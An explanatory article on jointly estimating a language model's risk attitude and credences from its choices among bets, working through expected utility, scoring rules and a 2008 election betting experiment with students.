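# Estimating a language model's risk attitude and its credences together from its choices

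## Why a bet alone does not reveal a credence

Joint estimation of risk attitude and credence is a method from experimental economics that uses a person's choices among gambles to estimate both how likely the person thinks an event is and how much they dislike risk. Economists need to estimate the two together because a bet depends on both. Studies published in 2026 apply the method, or parts of it, to large language models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for wanting to know a model's credences. A medical model that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. These faults need different fixes, but the model's behaviour looks the same in both cases.

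A single choice between a bet and a sure payment does not reveal a model's credence, because the choice also depends on the model's attitude to risk. Suppose a prompt offers a model either $40 for certain or a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, and the model takes the $40. It might give the event a probability of 0.3 and choose by average payoff, since the ticket would then be worth only $30. It might also give the event a probability of 0.6, which makes the ticket worth $60 on average, but be risk-averse enough to prefer the sure $40.

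An evaluator could also make the opposite mistake, taking the same choice as a sign of caution when the model had only assigned the event a low probability. For this reason, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating subjective probabilities*, call subjective probabilities "an immediate confound" of inferences about behaviour.

### The terms

An agent's credence in an event, written π, is the probability the agent assigns to the event, as far as its choices or reports reveal one. π is 0.3 in the first explanation above and 0.6 in the second.

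Expected utility theory is the standard account of how credences lead to choices. An agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. The agent then adds up these products for each option and chooses the option with the largest total. For the ticket, the total is π × u($100) + (1 − π) × u($0).

Utility curvature is how fast the value of extra money falls as the amount grows. If the second $50 adds less for someone than the first, that person will prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. A common utility function, u(m) = m^(1−r) with r below 1, expresses curvature as a single number, the risk-aversion parameter r. When r = 0, utility equals the amount of money, and the agent is risk neutral. When r = 0.5, utility is the square root of the amount, so $100 is worth only twice as much as $25.

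We can use these to work out the second explanation exactly. For an agent with r = 0.5, the sure $40 has a utility of about 6.32, while the ticket, at a credence of 0.6, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore takes the money, and at the same credence it would do so for any r above about 0.44.

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount an agent finds exactly as good as a gamble. The ticket's certainty equivalent is $30 for the risk-neutral agent with a credence of 0.3 and $36 for the square-root agent with a credence of 0.6. Both are below $40, so both agents turn the ticket down.

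Choices are also noisy. A model sampled 50 times on the same prompt might take the $40 in 45 runs and the ticket in five. A noise parameter measures how often choices depart from the option with the higher expected utility. In the common logit version, the share of choices going to an option rises smoothly with its advantage in expected utility. Yamin and colleagues count this among the forms of "near-rational" decision making. Noise adds a third unknown, because a 90 per cent share for the sure amount could reflect a large advantage with a lot of noise or a small advantage with little.

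Asking the same question more often removes the sampling error but does not solve the main problem. Suppose a researcher varies the sure amount and finds the model exactly indifferent at $36. Every pair of values that satisfies π = 0.36^(1−r) explains this, including π = 0.36 with r = 0 and π = 0.6 with r = 0.5. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten gives the same equation. Economists say that such data do not identify π, meaning that even an unlimited amount of data would not narrow it to one value. Richer sets of bets carry more information in principle, but Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found in simulations that beliefs and utilities still trade off against each other when the only data are choices from a realistic number of bets.

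The curvature of an agent's utility function captures its whole risk attitude only if the agent maximizes expected utility. Frank Ramsey's 1926 method of measuring probability from preferences takes the agent's utilities as known and infers its credence from the odds at which it will bet. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) shows how this can fail even when the utilities are right. Suppose Alice and Bob both value money in proportion to its amount and both believe a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, but Bob will pay at most 10 cents. Ramsey's method gives Bob a credence of 0.1 in heads, although his actual credence is 0.5.

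In Neth's account, Bob gives a chance of one half a weight of less than one half when he values a gamble. An economist using only expected utility would fit Bob's price with an r of about 0.70 and attribute the whole effect to the curvature of his utility function. The two descriptions give the same price for this coin but can give different prices at other probabilities, so the choice of theory affects any credence a researcher infers with it.

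### What the word "credence" commits one to

*Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) defines subjective probabilities operationally, as those that lead an agent to make certain choices over outcomes that depend on an event. Under this definition, a model has a credence of 0.6 in an event if it chooses like an agent that assigns the event a probability of 0.6 and has a particular risk attitude, whether or not the model has any inner experience.

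Philosophers disagree about whether a credence estimated from choices describes anything beyond the person's preferences. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) distinguishes constructivism from realism. Constructivists hold that talk of someone's subjective probability is a way of talking about that person's preferences, while realists hold that the probability exists separately and that preferences help to measure it. Joint estimation works the same way on both views.

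A credence can be badly wrong about the world and still correctly explain why a model chose as it did. It can also differ from the probability the model states when prompted. Yamin and colleagues point out that a stated probability may have no connection to anything else the model does, so they test stated probabilities against decisions.

### Two blocks of choices

Adding choices with stated probabilities resolves the confound. The test then has two blocks. In the lottery block, the prompt states every probability. For example, the agent might choose between an even chance of $100 and each of a series of sure amounts. The point at which it switches from the gamble to the sure amount gives its certainty equivalent. If the agent takes the stated probability at face value, we can infer r from this switch without knowing any of its credences. In the betting block, the payoffs depend on an event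 whose probability the prompt doesn't state, so these choices depend on both π and r.

The table gives an example in which an agent's certainty equivalent for the $100 ticket in the betting block is $36. The first column lists possible results for the same agent in the lottery block.

| Sure amount as good as an even chance of $100 | Implied r | Credence that explains the $36 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 | 0.36 |
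| about $40 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| $25 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| about $6 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The betting data are identical in every row, so they fit every credence in the last column equally well. Identifying the right row requires the data from the lottery block.

In an earlier working paper, *Eliciting Beliefs*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009) describe the same sequence for human subjects. Researchers first use choices between lotteries with known probabilities to estimate the parameters of a model of choice, then use the fitted model to recover beliefs from bets. They call the recovered beliefs "fragile" in a constructive sense, meaning that a researcher has to commit to some model of decision making under risk to recover any belief, and a different model may yield a different belief.

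Fitting r first and then treating it as known when solving for π would overstate the precision of the result. If the lottery block places r only somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the certainty equivalent of $36 is compatible with any credence from about 0.54 to 0.66, however exactly the researcher has measured the $36. As Andersen and colleagues observe in the 2010 paper, a response that looks precise by itself can be a rather imprecise measure of the probability behind it. Joint estimation fits risk attitude, credences and noise in one likelihood over both blocks, so the estimate of π includes the uncertainty about r.

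### The transfer assumption

The correction assumes that the risk attitude shown in the lottery block also governs the betting block (the transfer assumption). If this assumption fails, the correction can make the credence estimate worse. Suppose a model shows r = 0.5 in the lotteries but values bets on real events at their average payoff. Its $36 then reflects a credence of 0.36, but a researcher who applies the fitted r will report 0.60.

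The assumption is a substantial one for people as well. In the 2010 version of their model that allows for probability weighting, Andersen and colleagues assume that a person distorts stated and subjective probabilities in the same way. They also find it plausible that people dislike uncertain odds in addition to disliking risk, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Still, their design gives the fitted risk attitude a fair chance of carrying over from one task to the other. The same students completed both tasks in one session for real money, and the prizes in both ran from $0 to $100, so the fitted curvature covered the amounts at stake in the bets. With a language model, there is less reason to expect the risk attitude fitted in one block of choices to apply in the other.

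The payoffs in a language model's bet are hypothetical. Economists who survey people about what they would pay for goods without a market, such as clean rivers, have long checked the answers against real payments where they could. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) apply that field's standards to language models and find that this check has no direct counterpart, because a model never pays. The same is true of designs that make it profitable to answer honestly, since they assume that the respondent has something at stake. Yamin and colleagues also avoid assuming any particular utility for a model. Experimenters can usually assume that people prefer more money to less, but Yamin and colleagues consider such an assumption strong and hard to justify for a model.

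*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes. These utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fit. Each model was then told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Language models judged the work without seeing which outcome was on offer. They preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When models were directly urged to do well, the judges preferred their work in 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

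This means that coherent choices in one format are weak evidence about what a model will do in another. It does not refute the transfer assumption, since both blocks of a battery elicit choices rather than effort.

A model also has no evident wealth beyond what the prompt gives it. Curvature makes sense for a person partly because $100 means less to someone who already has a great deal, and a person in an experiment has the same bank balance in both blocks. Alexander and Kling asked models to advise a household on a tax for cleaner water and varied the household's income. For the two newest models, each 1 per cent of extra income between $35,000 and $75,000 raised the tax they would accept by between 1.0 and 2.2 per cent. Surveys of people usually find well under 1 per cent. Mentioning income in only one block could therefore change the model's apparent utility of money considerably.

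Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, found a starker contrast when GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds. The model played an average of 1.1 rounds when given a "rich" persona with $10,000, and 37.4 when given a "poor" persona with $50. But the prompt also told the rich persona to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, and the poor one to take calculated risks. Those instructions may account for most of the gap, so the experiment is better evidence that instructions can change a model's risk-taking than that stated wealth can.

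The most awkward difference is that the prompt can change who is choosing. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, with which users mostly interact. On this view, a risk attitude belongs primarily to a character, and a different prompt may bring out a different character.

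*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued gambles almost exactly at their average payoff with no assigned personality, but became risk averse or risk seeking when the prompt gave it one. Openness to experience was the most influential trait. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) wrote six levels of risk tolerance into the prompts of models playing a simulated AI race, and therefore treats those levels as experimental conditions rather than psychological traits. The same problem can arise when no one deliberately assigns a persona. A question about coin flips may lead a model to answer as if it were doing a textbook exercise, while a question about an election or a patient may lead it to answer like a pundit or a doctor.

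The difficulty may be smaller with recent models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty equivalents for gambles with stated 50-50 odds and found that 2026 models tend to be steadier and closer to risk neutral than their predecessors, with Claude Opus 5 an exception. If a model were risk neutral in both blocks, the correction would change nothing, and its $36 could be read as a credence of 0.36.

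But their gambles all state the odds, and they warn that lottery answers may not predict behaviour in more agentic settings. They also did not try to separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values getting more of the good on offer. Under expected utility, r reflects both, so an r fitted to tokens need not apply to dollars. A careful designer can keep the persona, stated wealth, currency and range of payoffs the same across the two blocks. But the designer cannot remove the change from stated to unstated probabilities, because the betting block is meant to measure the model's credences when no probability is given.

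## How risk aversion distorts three kinds of bet

The same degree of risk aversion can make a credence look too low, too extreme or too close to one half, depending on the bet used to measure it. A researcher can ask the agent to name a sure price for a ticket, have it choose sides at a bookmaker's odds, or pay it for a reported probability. Each task has its own correction formula.

The formulas below assume an agent that maximizes expected utility with u(m) = m^(1−r), where 0 ≤ r < 1, and that counts only the money at stake in the task. The numbers are worked examples unless a study is named.

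### A sure price for a ticket

The researcher looks for the agent's certainty equivalent, c, for a ticket paying $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. In general, as Neth sets out, the credence equals the utility gap between the sure amount and the worst prize, divided by the gap between the best prize and the worst. Here the worst prize has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which leaves

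π = c^(1−r).

A price of 40 cents implies a credence of 0.40 if r = 0 and 0.63 if r = 0.5. Only the ticket is risky, and a risk-averse agent accepts a lower average payoff to avoid the chance of ending with nothing. Its price is therefore below its credence whether it thinks the event likely or unlikely, so correcting for risk aversion always raises the estimated credence.

### Choosing sides at a bookmaker's odds

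In the second task the agent has no safe option. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring beliefs as subjectively imprecise probabilities*, asked people to bet on or against an event with a series of bookmakers offering different odds. Each bookmaker's odds imply a "house probability" h, the inverse of the payout per dollar bet on the event. At h = 0.10, a winning $1 bet returns $10 if it was on the event and about $1.11 if it was against it. A losing bet returns nothing.

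The researcher looks for the house probability at which the agent switches sides. A risk-neutral agent bets on the event whenever its credence is above h, so it switches at h = π. For any other agent, the switch comes where the two bets have equal expected utility:

π × (1/h)^(1−r) = (1−π) × (1/(1−h))^(1−r).

Rearranging gives

π/(1−π) = [h/(1−h)]^(1−r).

The log odds of the credence are (1−r) times the log odds of the house probability. Because 1−r is between 0 and 1, the credence is closer to one half than the switching point is.

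Suppose the agent switches at h = 0.20, where a winning bet on the event returns $5 and a winning bet against it returns $1.25. At a credence of 0.20, both bets return $1 on average, but a risk-averse agent prefers the bet against the event because it wins a small prize four times in five rather than a large one once in five. An agent with r = 0.5 needs a credence of one third before the two bets are equally attractive. Favourites are distorted in the opposite direction, so for the same agent a switch at 0.80 implies a credence of two thirds. At h = 0.50 both prizes are $2, so a switch there implies a credence of one half whatever the value of r.

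### A report paid by the quadratic scoring rule

A scoring rule is a formula that sets an agent's payment based on the probability it reports and the outcome. The quadratic scoring rule pays 1 − (1−θ)² dollars for a report of θ if the event happens, and 1 − θ² dollars if it doesn't. A report of 0.70 therefore earns 91 cents if the event happens and 51 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 0.50 earns 75 cents either way.

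Raising θ slightly increases the first payoff at a rate of 2(1−θ) and reduces the second at a rate of 2θ. At the best report, the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss:

π × (1−θ) × u′(1−(1−θ)²) = (1−π) × θ × u′(1−θ²),

where u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more money. For a risk-neutral agent u′ is constant, so the best report is θ = π. Economists call a scoring rule with this property proper. With u(m) = m^(1−r), marginal utility is proportional to m^(−r), which gives

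π/(1−π) = [θ/(1−θ)] × [(1−(1−θ)²)/(1−θ²)]^r.

This is a special case of a general correction for proper scoring rules that Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) derive in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*.

When θ is above one half, the second bracket is greater than 1, so the credence is higher than the report, and when θ is below one half, the credence is lower. The credence is further from one half than the report in both cases because this task does have a safe option, a report of 0.50, and risk-averse agents move towards it. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this happens under any smooth proper scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike, and that more risk-averse agents move their reports closer to 0.50.

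The next table applies the three formulas to one response each. Its non-zero values of r cover roughly the range that Andersen and colleagues estimated for students in their 2010 paper, from about 0.3 for the smallest prizes to 0.81 at $100.

| Response | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure price of $0.40 for a $1 ticket | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Switches sides at a house probability of 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
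| Reports 0.70 under the quadratic rule | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

### What an error in r costs

Across the table's range of r, the credence inferred from the sure price more than doubles, while the one inferred from the quadratic rule rises by only nine points. But the three rows describe agents with different credences, so the next table gives a fairer comparison. It shows the credence the researcher would infer from each task if the agents' true r were 0.5 but the researcher had mistakenly fitted 0.6.

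| True credence | From a sure price | From bookmaker bets | From the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

For credences in the middle of the range, risk aversion distorts estimates from a sure price far more than estimates from the other two bets. At a credence of 0.70, it shifts the estimate by about five points with a sure price and about one point with the quadratic rule. For events the agent thinks very likely, it distorts estimates from the bookmaker bets most, because the prizes on the two sides are then very unequal.

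The difference comes from the payoffs. The ticket can pay nothing, and the power function is steepest near zero, so r matters a great deal there. A report of 0.70 under the quadratic rule pays either 51 or 91 cents, and the utility function is much closer to a straight line between those amounts.

Two results from human experiments are consistent with this. In the 2010 paper, Andersen and colleagues raised and lowered r by 0.05 while holding the other parameters fixed. The credence they inferred for one event fell from 0.730 to 0.728 with the higher r and rose to 0.735 with the lower r. These changes are tiny, but they are opposite to the direction the formula above implies. The researchers' model also contained a second curvature parameter and a noise parameter, and it pooled the quadratic rule with another scoring rule, so the formula is only a rough guide to how their estimates move.

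Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, corrected reports without assuming a utility function. Their participants first reported the probability that a coin was biased and were paid by the quadratic rule. They then chose among gambles with the same payoffs but stated probabilities. The researchers used these choices to infer which stated probability would have led each person to a given report. For the 18 people whose answers they could use, the correction changed reports by an average of 3.6 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The corrections may be small partly because the stakes were small, since the most anyone could earn from a report was a little over half a US dollar.

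A designer who is unsure of r therefore has a good reason to use the quadratic rule, but the rule penalizes small misreports very little. An agent with a credence of 0.60 loses 10 cents on average if it takes a sure 50 cents instead of the $1 ticket, but only one cent if it reports 0.50 instead of 0.60 under the quadratic rule. With so little at stake, a noisy agent may give widely scattered reports, and the researcher has to rely more on the noise parameter. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs: Proper Scoring Rules, Incentives, Stakes and Hedging*, found that reports were more scattered but less biased when payments were hypothetical. Their participants were current and former university students in Burkina Faso. The result is suggestive for language models, whose payoffs are always hypothetical, but a model may not respond to the lack of real money as these people did.

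### Where the formulas stop working

As r approaches 1, the sure-price formula gives a credence close to 1 for any price above zero, and the bookmaker formula gives a credence close to one half for any switching point. The responses then contain almost no information about the credence. When r is 1 or more, this family of utility functions makes a payoff of zero infinitely bad, so both formulas fail. The quadratic formula still works, because a report strictly between 0 and 1 never pays zero. At r = 1, a report of 0.70 implies a credence of 0.81.

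The assumption about wealth can matter as much as r itself. Suppose that the agent values the sure price and the ticket as additions to $1 it already has. Neth's general formula then applies to the totals. For a price of 40 cents and r = 0.5, the credence is

π = (√1.40 − √1)/(√2 − √1) = 0.44,

compared with 0.63 when the agent has no other money. At $10 of wealth the answer is 0.41, almost the same as for a risk-neutral agent. Over such a small range of total wealth, the square-root function is nearly straight.

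That calculation keeps r at 0.5, which is a mistake if r came from a lottery block analysed without any wealth. Suppose the agent in that block valued an even chance of $1 at 25 cents, which implies r = 0.5 when wealth is left out. If the researcher assumes $1 of wealth in the lottery block too, the fitted r rises to about 3.25, which is possible because no total is zero any longer. The inferred credence is then 0.67, close to the original 0.63. In this example, the wealth assumption seriously distorts the inferred credence only when the researcher applies it to just one block, so it is safer to use the same assumption in both.

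Wealth also determines whether the size of the payoffs matters. Without wealth in the formulas, multiplying every payoff by ten changes none of the three. Armantier and Treich therefore point out that, contrary to a common belief, paying people less doesn't necessarily make their reports more truthful. In their experiment, reports about dice rolls were significantly more biased when the payments were ten times as large. No single r in the formula above can explain that result, so an r fitted to small lotteries may undercorrect reports made for large prizes.

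An agent may also gain or lose from the event itself. If a risk-averse agent will receive an extra 50 cents if the event happens, it will report a lower probability than it otherwise would, to earn more from the scoring rule if the event doesn't happen. Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of $1, it then reports truthfully only if its credence is one quarter, or if it is certain either way. A prompt that asks a model to forecast on behalf of a company that profits from the event could create the same problem.

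The last limit is probability weighting, as in the case of Neth's Bob. If agents give extra weight to whichever outcome pays less, the safe report of 0.50 becomes attractive over a range of credences. In a numerical example from Kothiyal and colleagues, every agent with a credence between 0.43 and 0.57 reports exactly 0.50, so no formula can recover the credence from that report. They add that people in experiments report exactly 0.50 very often. They propose adding a fixed amount to the payoff when the event happens, so that this outcome always pays at least as much as the other. Agents with different credences then give different reports.

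They combine this with a correction that needs no utility function, which Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) introduced for the ordinary quadratic rule in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*. The researcher collects the agent's reports for events with many different stated probabilities. If the agent reports 0.65 both for an uncertain event and for an event with a stated probability of 0.70, its inferred credence in the uncertain event is 0.70. This matching corrects for utility curvature and probability weighting together, so the researcher doesn't need to know either.

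Andersen and colleagues (2010) note that this method requires the same tasks and incentives for stated and unstated probabilities. It also relies on a version of the transfer assumption. A model that repeats the stated number whenever a prompt contains one would appear to need no correction, even if it shaded its reports about real events towards one half.

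## Lotteries and scoring rules: the 2008 election experiment

In the last week of October 2008, Andersen and colleagues asked 140 students at the University of Central Florida to bet on the US presidential election. The students also chose between lotteries with stated odds. The 2010 working paper gives the full likelihood function, so we can follow each step from the students' choices to an estimated credence.

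### The bets and the lotteries

Students completed the betting block first. For each bet, they moved a slider to report a whole percentage between 0 and 100, and the screen showed what they would earn if the event happened and if it didn't. Half of the students faced the quadratic scoring rule with a top payment of $100, under which a report of 75 per cent earned $93.75 if the event happened and $43.75 otherwise. The other half faced a linear rule, which paid the reported percentage in dollars if the event happened and the rest of the $100 if it didn't, so the same report earned $75 or $25.

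Before betting, the students took the Eyes Test, in which people judge what someone is thinking from a picture of their eyes. One bet was on whether a randomly chosen man in the session had scored higher on it than a randomly chosen woman. Three more were on the election: whether a Democrat would win the presidency, whether the winner would lead the popular vote by at least 5 percentage points, and whether the winner would lead by at least 10. Students also made three bets on the colour of balls in bingo cages, but the paper doesn't analyse these.

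In the lottery block, each student made 45 choices between two lotteries. The prizes ran up to $1 in 15 of the pairs, up to $10 in another 15 and up to $100 in the remaining 15, so the researchers could see whether students became more cautious as the stakes rose. The researchers paid students for one bet and one lottery choice, both drawn at random. Students earned about $90 on average, although one earned $3 and another $205.

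### The joint likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that a model with those values assigns to the choices people made. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the values that maximize this probability. The expected utility version of the model needs four parameters: two for utility, one for noise, and one for the credence.

For utility, Andersen and colleagues use the expo-power function:

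u(m) = [1 − exp(−α × m^(1−r))] / α.

As α approaches 0, the expo-power function becomes the power function m^(1−r) used in the earlier sections. Economists often describe curvature by relative risk aversion, which equals r at every amount under the power function. Under the expo-power function it equals r + α(1−r) × m^(1−r), so when α is positive, relative risk aversion rises as the amounts grow.

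The next step is to predict choices between lotteries from their expected utilities, written EU. The chance that a student picks the right-hand lottery (R) over the left-hand one (L) is

P(R) = exp(EU_R/(νμ)) / [exp(EU_L/(νμ)) + exp(EU_R/(νμ))].

Here μ is the noise parameter, and choices approach coin flips as it grows. The term ν, a correction proposed by the economist Nathaniel Wilcox, is the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. Expected utilities differ far less between two $1 lotteries than between two $100 lotteries, so without ν the model would predict nearly random choices when stakes are small.

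The researchers estimated r = 0.30, α = 0.03 and μ = 0.07 from the lotteries alone. A student with these values would find a 50 per cent chance of $1 about as good as a sure 37 cents, and a 50 per cent chance of $100 about as good as a sure $28. The model predicts that this student would choose a sure $40 over a 50 per cent chance of $100 about 85 per cent of the time.

The betting block uses the same utility function, but the unknown credence π replaces the stated probabilities. A report of θ has the expected utility

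EU(θ) = π × u(payment if the event happens) + (1−π) × u(payment if it doesn't).

The slider has 101 positions, so the model treats each report as a choice among 101 lotteries:

P(θ) = exp(EU(θ)/(νμ)) / Σ exp(EU(j)/(νμ)),

where the sum runs over every report j from 0 to 100 per cent. The report with the highest expected utility is the most likely, its neighbours are nearly as likely, and reports that would cost a lot are rare.

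The last step is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities for both blocks:

log L(r, α, μ, π) = Σ log P(lottery choice) + Σ log P(report).

A computer then searches for the four values that maximize this total. Since π appears only in the second sum, the lottery choices provide no direct information about it. They identify r and α, and the reports then identify π given those values. The reports also provide some information about r, α and μ, but much less than the lottery choices do. The paper fits each event separately, so each fit combines 140 reports with about 6,300 lottery choices.

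These fits pool the students. The main version of the model gives everyone the same credence, utility function and noise, apart from an adjustment for the scoring rule. The researchers also fitted versions in which the parameters vary with sex, age, grades and graduate status.

### The corrected credences

The students were moderately risk-averse, and their estimated relative risk aversion rose with the stakes, from 0.49 at $25 to 0.81 at $100. The table shows how this affected the estimated credences. Its last column uses rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people value money unevenly and also weight probabilities.

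| Event | Average report | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man outscores woman on the Eyes Test | 43% | 42% | 42% |
| Democrat wins the presidency | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

Under expected utility, the correction is clear for the winner of the election and for the 10-point lead. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these two credences are 74 to 87 per cent and 11 to 25 per cent, and each excludes the average report for its event. For the other two events, the correction is too small to distinguish from zero.

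Andersen and colleagues found the uncorrected 71 per cent puzzling, since public opinion that week strongly favoured Obama. Traders on the Iowa prediction market put his chance at about 85 per cent, and an Irish bookmaker had begun paying out on him two weeks before the experiment ended. The corrected 80 per cent is closer to the traders' figure, but this only weakly supports the method, because the students could have disagreed with the traders. The researchers also argue that risk aversion makes the market price too low, so an estimate of 93 per cent wouldn't be evidence against the method. Obama won by about seven points, but one election can't show whether his chance had been 71, 80 or 93 per cent. The bingo-cage bets would have allowed a firmer test, because the researchers knew what share of the balls was orange.

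The choice between the two theories moved the estimate by 13 points for the winner and by about the same for the 10-point lead. The rank-dependent version gives the better of two prizes a weight of p^γ instead of its probability p. With γ estimated at 0.72, an even chance of the better prize gets a weight of about 0.61. Neth's Bob did the opposite and gave such a chance too little weight. Since people still made cautious choices despite these optimistic weights, the fitted utility function has to curve more sharply, and the estimate of r rises from 0.30 to 0.49.

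The lottery data favour the rank-dependent version. In a likelihood ratio test of whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would, the statistic was 35.5, well above the 3.8 needed to reject expected utility at the 5 per cent level. But the credence estimates under the rank-dependent theory are much less certain. For the winner, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is 75 per cent, and the researchers couldn't calculate a reliable upper end because the estimate is so close to 100 per cent. The intervals from the two theories therefore overlap, despite the 13-point gap. Reporting only one of them would understate the uncertainty, since neither accounts for the possibility that the other theory is right.

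### How uncertainty about risk attitude reaches the credence

Andersen and colleagues used the bet on a 5-point lead to show why joint estimation matters. In the joint fit, the students' credence was 0.730, with a standard error of 0.079. When they fixed every other parameter at its best estimate, as if they knew it exactly, the estimated credence was still 0.730, but the standard error fell to 0.054.

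The joint fit widens the 95 per cent interval from about 0.62–0.84 to 0.58–0.88. The researchers describe the effect as small and attribute this to how precisely they had measured the other parameters. But holding those parameters fixed removes more than half of the variance (the square of the standard error). Not all of that reduction comes from fixing risk attitude, because they also fixed the noise.

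The expo-power function also explains why this credence fell slightly when the researchers raised r by 0.05, although the simple formula for the quadratic rule implies a rise. When r goes up and α stays the same, m^(1−r) shrinks, and at large amounts this outweighs the direct effect of r. With the rounded estimates from the lotteries, raising r from 0.30 to 0.35 increases relative risk aversion at $25 from 0.50 to 0.51, but lowers it at $100 from 0.83 to 0.74. For reports near the students' average, the quadratic rule pays between about $60 and $85, and at those amounts the higher r implies less risk aversion. The researchers were therefore testing a slightly smaller correction, so we should expect a lower credence.

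In a model with two curvature parameters, changing r alone is therefore a poor test of how much a credence depends on risk attitude. Moving r and α together along the range of values that the lottery data allow, as the joint standard error does, would be more informative.

### Why one event has two estimates

In the main results, the estimated credence for the 5-point lead is 0.62, with a standard error of 0.023. The check on standard errors starts from an estimate of 0.730, with a standard error more than three times as large. Both estimates assume expected utility and concern the same event, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ.

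An appendix to the paper contains a more detailed fit for this event. Unlike the main fit, it lets each parameter vary with the students' characteristics and estimates separate noise parameters for the lotteries (0.07) and the bets (0.23). For the baseline student, a man of 22 or younger without a high grade average who isn't a graduate student, the fit implies a credence of 0.77 under the quadratic rule and about 0.73 under the linear one.

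The second figure is close to 0.730, but the match may be a coincidence. The standard error for the baseline student under the quadratic rule works out at about 0.12, not 0.079, and Andersen and colleagues do not say which fit they used for the check.

The separate noise parameter is the most likely explanation. Random errors pull the average report towards the middle of the scale, because someone whose best report is 70 per cent has more room to err downwards than upwards. The larger the noise parameter, the more extreme the credence needed to produce the same average report. To see the size of this effect, we can put the published lottery estimates back into the model for the quadratic rule. With noise of 0.07 and a credence of 0.62, the model predicts an average report of about 57 per cent. With noise of 0.23, it predicts about 54 per cent for the same credence, and the credence has to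 rise to about 0.73 before the predicted average reaches 58 per cent. The students' actual average was 59 per cent.

If this explanation is right, an assumption about noise changed the estimate by 11 points, nearly as much as changing the risk theory did for the other two election bets. Risk aversion accounts for little of the correction here. Part of what the model counts as noise is probably disagreement, since students with different credences would also give scattered reports.

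Noise matters for the comparison of the two scoring rules too. Andersen and colleagues expect risk aversion to pull reports towards 50 per cent under both rules, so that every correction moves the credence away from 50. This is true of the quadratic rule. Under the linear rule, a risk-neutral person reports either 0 or 100 per cent, whichever side of one half their credence is on. Risk aversion does pull people back from those extremes, but with the power function the best report satisfies

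π/(1−π) = [θ/(1−θ)]^r.

When r is below 1, the credence is closer to one half than the report is. At r = 0.5, a report of 70 per cent implies a credence of 60 per cent, so the correction for risk aversion goes in the opposite direction.

The next table gives the fitted expected utility model's predictions under each rule for a student with a credence of 0.80 that a Democrat will win. They use the rounded estimates from the lotteries.

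| Rule | Best report | Average report with noise | Students' actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| Linear | 93% | 78% | 74% |

Without noise, the same credence should lead to very different reports under the two rules, but the students' average reports differ much less. Adding noise brings the model fairly close to both averages. The researchers found no significant difference between the credences inferred from the two rules, and they recommend the linear rule because it is easier to explain. But their detailed fit for the 5-point lead could hardly have detected a difference. With the baseline student's credence under the quadratic rule held at 0.77, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of the linear rule implies a credence under that rule of anywhere from 0.34 to 0.93.

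The interaction with noise also helps explain the 93 per cent estimate under rank-dependent utility. For someone who never makes errors, a report of 71 per cent under the quadratic rule would imply a credence of about 79 per cent under expected utility, but only about 73 per cent under the rank-dependent estimates. But the optimistic weights favour whichever outcome pays more, so they also make reports below 50 per cent more attractive. Once the model allows for errors, it predicts more of these low reports, so matching the students' average requires a more extreme credence.

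### Calibrating reports without a utility function

The main alternative to this approach is the matching method of *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, which compares a person's reports on uncertain events with their reports on events of known probability. In *Extracting Knowledge Using Decision Principles*, Wakker, Offerman and colleagues (2009) describe testing this method on 93 students.

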